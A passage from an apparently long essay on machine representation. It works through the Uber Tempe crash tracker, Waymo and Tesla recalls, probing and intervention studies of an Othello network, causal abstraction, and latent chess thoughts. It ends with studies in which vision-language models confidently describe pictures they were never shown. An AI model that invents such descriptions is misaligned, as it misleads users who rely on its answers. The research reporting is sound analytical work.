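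Several other models scored between 55 and 76 per cent, and it is hard to say which of them have the constancy that Burge's test requires. He describes the difference between sensing and perceiving as a "cut in nature", but these scores form a gradual series, and people score well short of 100. He could reply that weak constancy still counts, and that we should expect mistakes from a state that can be wrong. In that case a model that scores 55 per cent may perceive, as we do. We can't tell from the scores, because a model might reach 55 per cent by comparing the brightness of the highlights in the images, without separating the material from the light.

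## A driverless car that detected a pedestrian and misclassified her

Unlike a camera correcting its colours, a driverless car must pick out particular objects. Before the car can decide whether to brake, its software must work out that a cluster of laser echoes comes from one object, and then where that object is going. Engineers call this software a *tracker* and its record of a single object a *track*.

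On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had first responded to her 5.6 seconds earlier. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) obtained the car's data, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes how the software classified her from moment to moment.

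### How a tracker follows an object

Most driverless cars combine cameras, radar and *lidar*, which measures distance by timing the echoes of laser pulses. A typical tracker begins by grouping echoes that probably came from the same thing, such as forty points in roughly the shape of a person. It compares this group, called a detection, with the tracks it already has, and assigns it to the best match or starts a new track. A classifier then gives the track a label, such as "vehicle" or "pedestrian". The system uses the label and the track's earlier positions to predict where the object will be over the next few seconds. The planner, which chooses the car's speed and steering, compares that predicted path with the car's own.

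Many trackers combine old and new information with a *Kalman filter*, a method that Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. In a textbook example with one dimension, the filter uses an object's last position and speed to predict that it is now 10.0 metres ahead. The prediction has a variance of 4, which means a typical error of 2 metres. A reading then puts the object at 12.0 metres, with a variance of 1. The filter moves its prediction toward the reading by a fraction K, called the gain:

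K = 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8

estimate = 10.0 + 0.8 × (12.0 − 10.0) = 11.6 metres

new variance = (1 − 0.8) × 4 = 0.8

The estimate is closer to the reading because the reading was less uncertain, but it equals neither the reading nor the prediction. It can also be more accurate than both. If the object is at 11.7 metres, the reading was off by 30 centimetres and the estimate is off by only 10.

All this assumes that the reading came from the right object. The gap between a prediction and a reading has a variance of 4 + 1 = 5 here, or a standard deviation of about 2.2 metres, so a gap of 2 metres is not unusual. A reading at 20 metres would be about 4.5 standard deviations from the prediction, and a tracker would normally treat it as coming from something else. But if two people pass close to each other, the tracker may swap their readings, and each track will then have an accurate position but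 follow the wrong person.

Suppose the object at 11.6 metres is a pedestrian walking away at a steady 1.4 metres a second, and she passes behind a parked van. No echo from her reaches the car. The filter keeps predicting her position, adding 0.7 metres every half second. It also raises the variance each time, say by 0.5, because she may have changed speed. After a second and a half, the track puts her at 13.7 metres with a variance of 2.3. If she has stopped behind the van, the track is wrong, although no reading caused the error. Trackers usually delete a track that has gone too long without a reading, but until then the track represents a person whom none of the car's sensors can detect.

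### The last 5.6 seconds

Uber's car was a Volvo XC90 with a lidar unit on the roof, eight radars and eleven cameras. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. Just before ten at night, the car was heading north on Mill Avenue in the right-hand lane at about 45 miles an hour (20 metres a second). The woman was walking a bicycle across the road from the left, where there was no crosswalk.

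Uber's software could label an object a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown. The label affected the goal the software assigned to the object. It normally predicted that a vehicle in a lane would continue along that lane. Unknown objects had no goal, so the software treated them as static and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. The software also used an object's tracking history, meaning its earlier positions, to predict its path, but when the label changed, it made the prediction without that history.

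| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (from radar) | none; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | static; not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | vehicle | static; not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the left of the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between static and along the left lane |
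| 2.6 | bicycle | static; not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | other | static; partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, fully in its path |

Until the last second or so, the software treated the object as static each time it changed the label, and if the label lasted, it predicted that the object would travel along the left lane. The woman's earlier positions would have shown that she was moving steadily to the right, but the software dropped them from its calculation with every change of label. Radar had even estimated a speed 5.6 seconds before impact. Four tenths of a second later, lidar registered an unknown object, which the software took to be new, and it could no longer determine a velocity.

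At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the object by passing to its right, which is where the woman was heading. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and avoiding her would have taken harder braking than the system allowed. Uber had also built in a one-second delay before emergency braking, called "action suppression", to keep false alarms from making the car brake or swerve violently. After that second, the car still couldn't avoid the collision within its braking limit. Uber had designed the system to sound an alarm and slow the car gradually in that situation, but not to brake fully to soften the impact.

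The operator, whose phone was streaming a television show, had been looking down until about a second before the collision. She took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour. The NTSB gives the operator's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it lists include Uber's poor assessment of risk, its weak supervision of its operators, and the woman's decision to cross there.

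### Where the error was

The sensors responded to her. The system reported no sensor failure during the trip, and radar detected her when the car was still about 107 metres away. The cameras may have contributed less, since she becomes visible in the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before impact. By then lidar, which supplies its own light, had been registering her for more than three seconds.

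The software was also right that there was an object on the road, and nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that it got the object's location wrong. The error is therefore like mistaking a bear for a person, because the software picked out the right thing but misrepresented what kind of thing it was.

The labels were wrong in different ways. "Vehicle" was false, and "other" was uninformative. "Bicycle" was partly true, because she was pushing one and some of the laser echoes presumably came off its frame. But the software used the label to predict that the object would ride along the lane, so for this system the label represented something closer to "someone cycling up the road", which was false.

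"Static" is harder to judge. At 5.2 seconds the software couldn't determine how the object was moving, so perhaps the word was only a placeholder and the system represented nothing about her movement. But at 1.5 seconds the planner chose a route that would have been safe only if the object stayed where it was, which counts against this reading. If use helps to determine content, the state wrongly represented her as standing still.

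The software also failed to track her as one object over time. Each time its label for her changed, it treated her as a new object, so it represented one woman crossing a road as a series of short-lived objects, each in roughly the right place. An engineer who checked the positions one by one might find nothing wrong with them, but the software had lost the information that the thing now in the left lane was the same thing that had been further to the left a second earlier. Burge requires perception to pick out particulars, and for something that moves, this includes tracking the same particular from one instant to the next.

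In the final 1.2 seconds, the software misclassified her as a bicycle but correctly represented something in the car's way and an imminent collision, which was all that still mattered. The car didn't brake hard because Uber had designed it not to in those circumstances. Baker and colleagues would class this as misuse. False content therefore explains why the car didn't brake for her in the first 4.4 seconds after detection, but not why it didn't brake hard after that.

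### Whether the content is an idle label

An engineer could describe the whole sequence as a chain of causes, without using the word "represent". Laser echoes produced an array of numbers, and a classifier turned the array into a code. When the code changed, a routine ignored a list of earlier numbers and returned a set of coordinates. The planner slows the car for an object only when the object's coordinates overlap with the planned route, and these didn't. The programmers named one of the codes "vehicle", but the name had no effect on how the car behaved.

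The philosopher Frances Egan defends a careful version of this view about brains as well as machines. She holds that science explains a system by the mathematical function it computes, and that talk of objects and properties in the world is a *gloss* we add for our own purposes.

The objection is right that content doesn't cause the car's behavior. Someone with the code and all the numbers could predict everything the car did without knowing what any of the numbers stood for.

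That person, however, wouldn't find anything wrong, because the software ran as Uber had written it and the rule about overlapping coordinates gave the result it was supposed to give. To identify the failure, we have to compare the coordinates with where the woman actually went. Saying only that the numbers didn't match the road doesn't avoid talk of content, because numbers match or fail to match a road only under some rule that pairs them with places. Under a sufficiently odd rule, the same coordinates would have been correct. But the rule isn't just the investigator's choice. The planner compares the object's coordinates directly with those of the car's own route, and it steers a real car by that route, so the pairing that makes sense of the steering also determines where the object's coordinates put the woman.

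The car slowed from 44.8 miles an hour at 3.9 seconds before the crash to 43.8 at 1.5 seconds because it was going to turn right at the next junction. Someone who saw only the speeds might conclude that it had begun to respond to her. The objector can distinguish the two explanations by tracing which variable reached the brakes, but the reason anyone would trace it is that one variable concerns a junction and the other concerns a person.

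Attributing content also helps to show what would have made a difference. Uber's limits allowed deceleration to increase by 5 metres per second squared each second, to a maximum of 7. At 44.8 miles an hour, the car would have needed about 42 metres to stop: 26 while the braking built up and another 16 at the maximum. It was 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before impact, so it could have stopped without an emergency manoeuvre if the software had predicted then that the pedestrian would cross its lane.

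Uber's later changes fit this diagnosis. The company changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and to allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It also removed the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time. Because Uber changed several things at once, the simulation doesn't show how much keeping the tracking history would have helped on its own. Many other edits would also have changed the numbers the program computed, but Uber had a reason to choose these because it was asking how the software had represented what the woman was doing.

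Egan could accept most of this. For her, the gloss connects a computation with the success or failure we wanted to explain, and in an accident investigation that connection is most of what anyone wants. It then matters much less whether we call the connection part of the explanation or a gloss on it. Ramsey's comparison with a firing pin also fits a tracker poorly, because a pin only passes on a movement, while the track of someone behind a van keeps changing even when the sensors supply nothing to pass on. None of this answers Dretske's worry that such states mean something only to us, but the contents can explain the crash even if they depend entirely on what Uber built the car to do.

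### School buses, glare and floodwater

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reported a failure in December 2025 that also lay in the content. Drivers in the United States generally have to stay stopped for a school bus while its red lights are flashing. Waymo's cars would stop, or begin to, and then drive on too early. Waymo explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), published by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. The software is designed to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. In August 2025 Waymo changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes determined that it might be holding up the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off to clear the way.

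The cars were yielding to the bus, so they had registered it, and Waymo states that the sensors remained fully functional. The mistake was about what the bus was doing. A bus letting children off is not trying to move, so a car waiting for it is presumably not in its way. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions, and the recall covered 3,067 vehicles.

The main repair was made at a later stage than the one where the error occurred. The new software gives staying stopped for a school bus priority over clearing the way, so a car could misjudge the bus and still act correctly. This may not have been enough. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Austin's school district counted five more incidents that November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, NHTSA opened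 an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the recall had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, so the misjudged bus may be only part of the explanation.

A failure can also begin with the sensor reading. Tesla's driver-assistance system relies on cameras alone, and NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes crashes in which glare or airborne material such as dust degraded what the cameras could register. In crashes that the agency reviewed, the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. If a car leaves too little trace in the pixels, no later stage of processing can recover it. Tesla also designed the system to detect when its cameras are impaired and warn the driver, but in these crashes it did so only immediately before impact or not at all. This second failure is in the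 content *about* the readings, as when a parking unit's diagnostics miss a damaged transducer. NHTSA has moved the case to a more detailed stage of investigation and has not yet reached a final finding.

In April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40-mile-an-hour road. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove in. The sensor reading and the perceptual content both seem to have been right, but the response was wrong, as it was in the last 1.2 seconds before the Uber crash.

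Engineers can't always separate the stages this clearly. Waymo's cars drove into closed lanes in freeway construction zones that spring. The company blamed a failure to recognise the zone "and/or" giving too much weight to avoiding other hazards, in the filing that became NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo's June update was meant to correct both problems. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eleven more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, after which Waymo took its cars off freeways.

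## A network that plays Othello and the tests for what it represents

Uber's engineers had written the variables for an object's label and position, so the crash investigators knew where to look for them. A neural network learns its internal variables from examples, so researchers who want to know what it represents have to search its activations, the numbers its units produce as it runs, and then show that what they find affects what the network does. They have studied one small network, which plays the board game Othello, in unusual detail.

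The network receives only a list of moves, such as "E3, D3, C4", with no board or rules. The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* compares it to a crow that starts announcing the next moves of a game. The list corresponds to the echo that reaches a parking sensor, and the arrangement of discs on the board corresponds to the wall.

The comparison isn't perfect. Anyone who knows the rules of Othello can work out the exact board position from a list of moves, so the network doesn't face the ambiguity that Burge thinks perception must overcome. Most of the games were also played only inside a computer program. But researchers can calculate the true board position after every move and compare it with what they find in the network.

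### Training on lists of moves

Othello starts with two black and two white discs in the middle of an eight-by-eight board. On each move, a player must place a disc so that it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between it and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs change colour, so the colour of a disc can depend on moves made all over the board.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small version of the kind of network behind chatbots to continue lists of Othello moves. Its vocabulary had 60 words, one for each square that starts empty. They trained one copy on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on games from a collection of about 140,000 played by people in championships. The network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time for the first copy, 5.17 per cent for the second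 and 93.29 per cent for an untrained network.

The network hadn't just memorised games. When the team removed every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves and trained a new copy on the rest, the copy's error rate was still only 0.02 per cent. But making legal moves doesn't prove that anything in the network represents the board, because it might have learned many correlations between moves without keeping track of the discs.

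### What a probe can show

The team therefore trained *probes*, small models that predict a chosen property from a network's activations. To build one for square D5, a researcher runs the network on many games and records one layer's 512 activations after each move. She pairs each set of activations with the true state of D5 (black, white or empty). She then trains the probe on 80 per cent of the pairs, leaving the network unchanged, and tests it on the rest.

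A *linear* probe gives each possible answer a score, which is a weighted sum of the activations:

score(black) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅₁₂x₅₁₂,

and picks the answer with the highest score. A *nonlinear* probe has an extra layer of units, so it can combine the activations in more complicated ways. The table gives the lowest error rate at any layer. A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong about 47 per cent of the time.

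| | Untrained network | Championship games | Random legal games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear probe | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

The untrained network is a control for the possibility that the probe computes the board itself. Nanda points out in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that a powerful enough probe could extract the moves from the activations and calculate the board from them. An untrained network also preserves some information about the moves, in a scrambled form, so the probe's error rate on it indicates how much of the board the probe can work out without the network's training. The nonlinear probe gets about a quarter of the squares wrong on the untrained network and about one in sixty on the best trained one, so the trained network must do most of the computation that turns moves into colours.

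The probe's success still shows only that the activations contain information about the board in a form the probe can extract. That is hardly surprising, since the list of moves already contains all of this information, but training changed its format. Because the researchers added the probe, its success doesn't show that anything in the network uses the activations in the same way.

### Changing one square

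To find out whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues changed its activations until the probe reported a different colour for one square. They used the rule that trains a network's weights, but applied it to the activations x:

new x = x − α × ∂L/∂x,

where L now measures how far the probe's report is from the desired board and α sets the size of the step. If later layers use the state of the board, the network should now predict the moves that are legal on the altered board.

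Suppose black opens at C5 (row C, column 5), which turns the white disc at D5 black. White can reply at C4, C6 or E6. If we change the network's state so that D5 is white again, the legal replies become B5, C4, D3, E6 and F5. If the change had no effect, the network would still predict C6 and miss B5, D3 and F5.

Changing one layer wasn't enough, because later layers also draw on activations from before the change and partly restored the original square. The team got the best results by repeating the change at every layer from the fourth onwards. They tested 1,000 boards that could occur in a legal game and 1,000 that couldn't. The network made an average of 0.12 errors per case on the possible boards and 0.06 on the impossible ones, counting both the illegal moves it predicted and the legal moves it missed. Without the change, the averages would have been 2.68 and 2.59.

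The impossible boards are the stronger test because no sequence of legal moves leads to them, so the network can't have learned the right next moves from its training games. Its later layers must respond to something very close to the state of the individual squares.

### Mine and yours

Because linear probes had done badly, Li and colleagues concluded that the network codes the board in an essentially nonlinear way. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network codes each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", from the point of view of the player whose turn it is. A linear probe trained on these labels was right up to 99.6 per cent of the time, compared with about 75 per cent for the earlier labels of black, white and empty.

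Simple arithmetic explains the difference. Suppose the activations contain one contribution for whether a square is mine or yours and another for whose turn it is. A disc is black if it is mine on black's turn or yours on white's turn. It is white if it is mine on white's turn or yours on black's turn. A linear probe for "black" therefore needs high scores for the first two combinations and low scores for the other two. But a linear probe's score for a combination is the sum of its scores for the parts, so

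(mine + black's turn) + (yours + white's turn) = (mine + white's turn) + (yours + black's turn).

The two sides contain the same four numbers, so the scores on the left can't both be higher than the scores on the right. A nonlinear probe can combine the two facts, which is why it succeeded. A probe can fail because the researcher chose labels that don't match how the network divides things up.

The finding also made interventions simpler. To change a square, Nanda and colleagues added a single vector in the direction of "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations at each layer. After they flipped a disc this way, the network made an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the change, and after they erased a disc, it made 0.02. They also found a linear code for which discs the latest move had flipped, and altering it changed the predictions too, though less cleanly.

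From about the thirtieth move onwards, the legal moves often become readable at an earlier layer than the board, which suggests that the network doesn't always work out the board first. Late in the game, an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so the network may have a shortcut that doesn't need the whole board. Changing the board state in these late positions still changed the predictions appropriately, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the network seems to use both routes. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, a set of slides from 2023, describes something similar in smaller networks. Even a network with a single layer had linear information about the board, but the networks used such information only in certain layers and at certain lengths of game.

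### Three tests

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) sets out three requirements for an internal state to represent a property in a task. The state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform the task, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property. The first two requirements correspond roughly to Levels 1 and 3 in Baker and colleagues' scheme.

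| Test | Evidence that would meet it | Evidence from the Othello network |
|---|---|---|
| Information | A probe reads the property on new inputs, and does much worse on an untrained network | 1.7% error, against 26.2% at the same layer of an untrained network |
| Use | Changing the state changes the output in the way the property would predict | Changing one square changes the predicted moves to match |
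| Misrepresentation | The state is false on some occasion, and the output goes wrong in a way that its false content explains | After a change, the network predicts moves that are legal on the false board but illegal on the real one |

The evidence for misrepresentation is the weakest of the three, because the experimenters produced the errors. It would be better to examine mistakes the network makes by itself. The copy that learned from championship games predicts an illegal move about one time in twenty. Suppose a probe showed that in many of these cases the network encoded a square as "mine" when it was "yours", and that the move would have been legal if the square had been "mine". The false content would then explain the mistake. If the probe showed the right board, the fault would lie in a later step, as it did in the last 1.2 seconds before the Uber crash.

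Ramsey's objection that a detector may be only a relay is weaker here than for the frog, because each square affects many possible moves and each move depends on several squares together.

Error raises a further difficulty. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network whose task is to tell whether two things are the same. It works well, except that one odd pair puts it into its "same" state although the things differ. It is hard to justify calling this a misrepresentation, because an algorithm with the exception built in fits the network's behaviour perfectly. Under that algorithm, the state means "the same, or this odd pair" and is never wrong, just as the frog's state is never wrong if it means "fly or pellet".

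They offer two reasons for preferring the description that allows for error. A larger system may treat the network's answer as a mistake and tend to correct it, and the simpler algorithm may better predict what the network will do next. Training may give a third reason, if it strengthened the state's connections because of the pairs that really were the same rather than the odd one.

### Causal abstraction with four shapes

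*Causal abstraction* gives the loose phrase "using information" an exact meaning by comparing a network with an algorithm while changing both in matching ways. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, illustrate it with a task that psychologists have also given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of shapes and should answer yes if the shapes match in both pairs or differ in both pairs, and no otherwise. The answer is yes for a pair of triangles and a pair of squares, but no for a pair of triangles followed by a triangle and a square.

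A smaller version of their example has five steps.

1. **State the algorithm.** Let A be the answer to "Are the first two shapes the same?" and B the answer to "Are the last two the same?" The final answer is yes if A and B agree.
2. **Describe the network.** Code a triangle as 0 and a square as 1. One hidden unit calculates p = |x₁ − x₂|, another calculates q = |x₃ − x₄|, and the output is |p − q|, where 0 means yes.
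3. **Propose an alignment.** Pair p with A and q with B, so that 0 means "same" and 1 means "different".
4. **Swap a value.** Run the network on a second input, the source, and copy its value of p into a run on the first input, the base. Do the same with A in the algorithm, and compare the final answers.
5. **Repeat** with many bases and sources, and calculate how often the two agree.

| | Network | Algorithm |
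|---|---|---|
| Base: triangle, triangle; triangle, square | p = 0, q = 1, output 1 (no) | A same, B different: no |
| Source: square, triangle; triangle, triangle | p = 1, q = 0, output 1 (no) | A different, B same: no |
| Base, with p and A copied from the source | p = 1, q = 1, output 0 (yes) | A different, B different: yes |

Researchers call the swap in step 4 an *interchange intervention*, and the percentage in step 5 the interchange intervention accuracy. A single agreement is weak evidence that a pairing is correct, because this swap would also have agreed if we had wrongly paired q with A and p with B. The wrong pairing fails when the base is four triangles, because copying q leaves the network's answer at yes, while copying A changes the algorithm's answer to no. With the correct pairing, the network and the algorithm agree for all 256 combinations of base and source.

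The general condition is

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

Here L is the low-level system, such as the network, and H is the high-level algorithm. The function τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and ω translates each intervention i on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. The equation holds if intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same state as translating the intervention first and then running the algorithm.

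In a trained network, a variable such as A seldom corresponds to a single unit. Researchers therefore change the coordinates of the activations before swapping values, usually with a learned rotation. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that a network trained on the shape task matched the algorithm only after such a rotation. The directions for "mine" and "yours" in the Othello network aren't single units either.

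### Any algorithm in any network

The result of a causal abstraction analysis depends on how freely we can choose the mapping. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that simple accounts of implementing a computation are trivial, because almost any object counts as implementing one if we can map its states to the computation's states however we like. Causal abstraction seems stricter, because the mapping must still hold when we intervene on those states.

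Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that it isn't strict enough if the change of coordinates can be any reversible function. On five assumptions, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves the task, for interchange interventions of the kind just described:

- the possible inputs can be listed, even if the list never ends (as with sentences);
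- no layer loses any information about the input;
- at every layer, some activations would produce each possible output;
- the network has room for the steps of the algorithm in the right order;
- the network solves the task.

Roughly, the proof works because each layer still contains the whole input. A sufficiently complicated mapping can recover that input, calculate what the algorithm would do after the swap, and choose activations that make the network output the same answer. The mapping is then carrying out the algorithm itself, much as an overly powerful probe would itself compute what it was meant to find in the network.

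Their experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that couldn't do the task. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and has to supply "Juana". The algorithm determines the order of the names, then picks the one that hasn't just been repeated. When the team used a complex nonlinear mapping to match this algorithm to language models with random weights, agreement reached 100 per cent. A model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only at about training step 3,000, yet the most complex mapping gave nearly perfect agreement from the start. Agreement under a linear mapping rose roughly in step with the model's performance.

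The obvious remedy is to allow only linear mappings. There is some independent reason to do this, because each layer starts by taking weighted sums of its input activations, so the network can easily use whatever a linear mapping finds. But researchers who assume linear codes can't use the method to discover whether networks have them. Geiger and colleagues mention small networks that store a sequence of symbols partly in the *size* of a vector, so that symbols at different positions share a direction and a linear mapping wouldn't separate them. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear view because of their results, but say they can't justify it formally. Even their linear mappings sometimes agreed with the algorithm more often than the model got the answer right, which suggests that such mappings can learn part of the task themselves.

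Another remedy is to test the mapping on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues found the mapping with one set of names and tested it on different names, agreement was low. Geiger and colleagues base their reply on generalisation. They accept that in a minimal sense a network implements every algorithm that some mapping fits to it, but they deny that each of these algorithms explains what the network does. If a child compares pairs of shapes by the algorithm in the example, we can predict that she will also be able to compare pairs of arrows once she can tell up from down. A mapping tailored to one set of inputs supports no such prediction.

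The appeal to generalisation seems the better reply, because it doesn't require us to decide in advance how networks store things. But it makes the choice of algorithm depend partly on what we want to predict. Williams and colleagues welcome this, since they doubt that a network has one true division into parts. They compare the choice to one in biology, where researchers study cells, organs or whole animals depending on what they want to explain.

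The Othello evidence stands up fairly well to this objection. The 2022 interventions relied on nonlinear probes and repeated adjustments, which might in principle have put an answer into the network rather than altering a state already there. The 2023 interventions used one fixed direction for each state of a square, and the same direction worked across games. An intervention that simple can carry out little of the algorithm itself.

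### Silent thoughts in a chess model

A state can affect the output without being used for what it represents. *The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026) gives an example from a language model that plays chess. Some models do part of their reasoning without writing words, by feeding the vector from the last layer back in as the next input. Researchers often assume that these vectors, called latent thoughts, work as a scratchpad.

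Kshirsagar trained Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, on about 12,000 chess positions, each written as a line of text. The trained model produced four latent thoughts, then a written explanation and a move. In a second stage, reinforcement learning rewarded it for good legal moves. Its share of legal moves rose from 48 to 61 per cent on 100 test positions, but it still found the best move only about one time in ten.

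He then ran the model under six conditions, before and after the reinforcement learning. (The final model scored 58 per cent in this run instead of 61, a difference he puts down to numerical variation between runs.)

| What filled the four positions | Legal moves before reinforcement learning | Legal moves after |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own latent thoughts | 48% | 58% |
| One average vector, taken from 30 other boards | 48% | 58% |
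| Random vectors of the usual size | 48% | 60% |
| Nothing (positions removed) | 44% | 57% |
| Padding, to keep the original length | 39% | 53% |
| Zeros | 1% | 9% |

Replacing the thoughts with an average from other boards did no harm, which suggests that they contained nothing about the particular board that the model needed for a legal move. The thoughts also hardly differed from board to board, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. Small differences between them could still matter, but using the average removes those differences too.

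The large effect in the last row doesn't pass the test of use. Removing the battery from a parking unit also stops the beeps, but that doesn't show that the battery represents distance. The model was never given a vector of zeros in training, so the collapse may show only that it fails on unfamiliar input.

The thoughts do have some effect on the model's choices. Random vectors changed the move it chose in 18 of the 100 positions before reinforcement learning and in 9 afterwards, though the share of legal moves stayed about the same. The vectors may have changed the choice between moves that the model rated almost equally. When Kshirsagar repeated the tests on the final model with 1,000 positions, removing the thoughts made it perform slightly worse, a statistically significant difference, while the average and random vectors still did not. Each version of the model comes from a single training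 run, so another run might give different figures. The result also concerns only the latent thoughts. The model has the position in its prompt and may represent the pieces elsewhere.

Kshirsagar compares his results with those for Switch, a model that reasons about mathematics without writing out its steps. On problems that Switch had solved using its latent steps, replacing those steps with zeros cut accuracy from 100 to 33.3 per cent, skipping them lowered it by 19 points, and replacing them with random vectors lowered it by 9.5. The three changes rank in much the same order of severity in both models, yet the Switch team concluded that the latent steps contribute to the model's answers, whereas Kshirsagar concludes that the content of his model's thoughts doesn't matter. Both could be right, because random vectors are the most relevant test of content, and they clearly harmed performance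 in Switch but not in the chess model.

### Which causal claims generalise

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers often draw conclusions about networks that their type of evidence can't support. They use Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question, with a chatbot's refusal of harmful requests as their example.

- **Association.** A probe predicts from the activations whether the chatbot will refuse. This supports the claim that refusal is readable at that layer, but not that the model represents refusal there.
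- **Intervention.** Changing the activations changes how often the chatbot refuses. This supports a claim about the conditions that the researchers tested, but not that they have found *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the change will work against new tricks for getting round the chatbot's safeguards.
- **Counterfactual.** For one harmful request that the chatbot answered, a certain change would have made it refuse. This supports a claim about that one run, but not about other requests.

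We can easily run a network again on the same input with one thing changed, but to reach the third level we also have to know what we changed. If cheerful texts in the data are always about holidays, a direction in the activations might stand for cheerfulness, for holidays or for both, and we can't determine which from experiments on those texts. Ribeiro's classifier had the same problem with wolves and snow. Joshi and colleagues call a set of hypotheses that the available evidence can't separate an *equivalence class*. They compare it to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet.

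In the Othello experiments, the impossible boards served the same purpose as the magnet. In legal games the colours of neighbouring squares depend on each other, so a network state that seems to represent D5 might instead represent a pattern that usually includes D5. The impossible boards break up some of these patterns, and the predicted moves still fitted the altered square. This supports the claim that changing the network's state for one square changes the predicted moves to match, at least in games of random legal moves. It doesn't support the stronger claim that the network always computes its moves from the board, and the late positions are evidence against that claim.

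## Vision-language models that answer without the picture

Kshirsagar's chess model made just as many legal moves after he replaced its latent thoughts with an average from other boards. Similarly, a vision-language model may give a confident and even correct answer without an image. It can also give a wrong answer when a probe can recover the right one from its activations.

### From pixels to words

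Most of these models have the three parts that *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026) describes: a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. Suppose someone asks about a 336-by-336-pixel photograph.

1. The *encoder* cuts the photograph into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which makes 24 × 24 = 576 patches, and turns each into a vector of, say, 1,024 numbers. Its layers then mix information between the patches.
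2. The *connector* converts each vector to the length that the language model uses for words, say 4,096 numbers.
3. The *language model* takes in the 576 picture vectors, followed by the vectors for the words of the question, and produces an answer piece by piece.

Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) note in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* that the connector in many models is just a linear map. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) point out in *Encoded but Unused* that each vector can draw only on what comes before it, so the picture vectors can't depend on a question that comes later. Any information they carry about the scene therefore came from the picture.

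Much of the conversion from pixel values to information about the scene happens in the encoder. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) used linear probes to predict the slant of textured surfaces from the vectors inside a vision-language model. The probes explained about 3 per cent of the variation in one measure of slant from the raw patch vectors and 99 per cent from the finished picture vectors.

Without a picture, the model's input sequence starts with the question. The model can still answer because it can continue any sequence of words, whereas a parking unit that receives no echo has no travel time to convert into a distance.

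### Answers about missing pictures

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) compiled 200 questions about pictures, ten in each of 20 categories ranging from chest X-rays to licence plates. They sent the questions without pictures to leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models confidently described the missing picture more than 60 per cent of the time. Asked what tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, each with anatomical details. Gemini 3 Pro reported exactly 98 people in a crowd it had not been shown.

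The team calls such an answer a *mirage*. A second copy of GPT-5 judged the responses and counted each one as a mirage unless it mentioned the missing picture or expressed some uncertainty. When the researchers added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models' mirage rates rose to 90–100 per cent.

The rate also depends on the questions and on the model's training. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) reports a test on CharXiv, a set of questions about charts, with the pictures removed. An older model, o3, still answered confidently 86.7 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for GPT-5. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, found rates between 57.3 and 75.0 per cent across 14 models.

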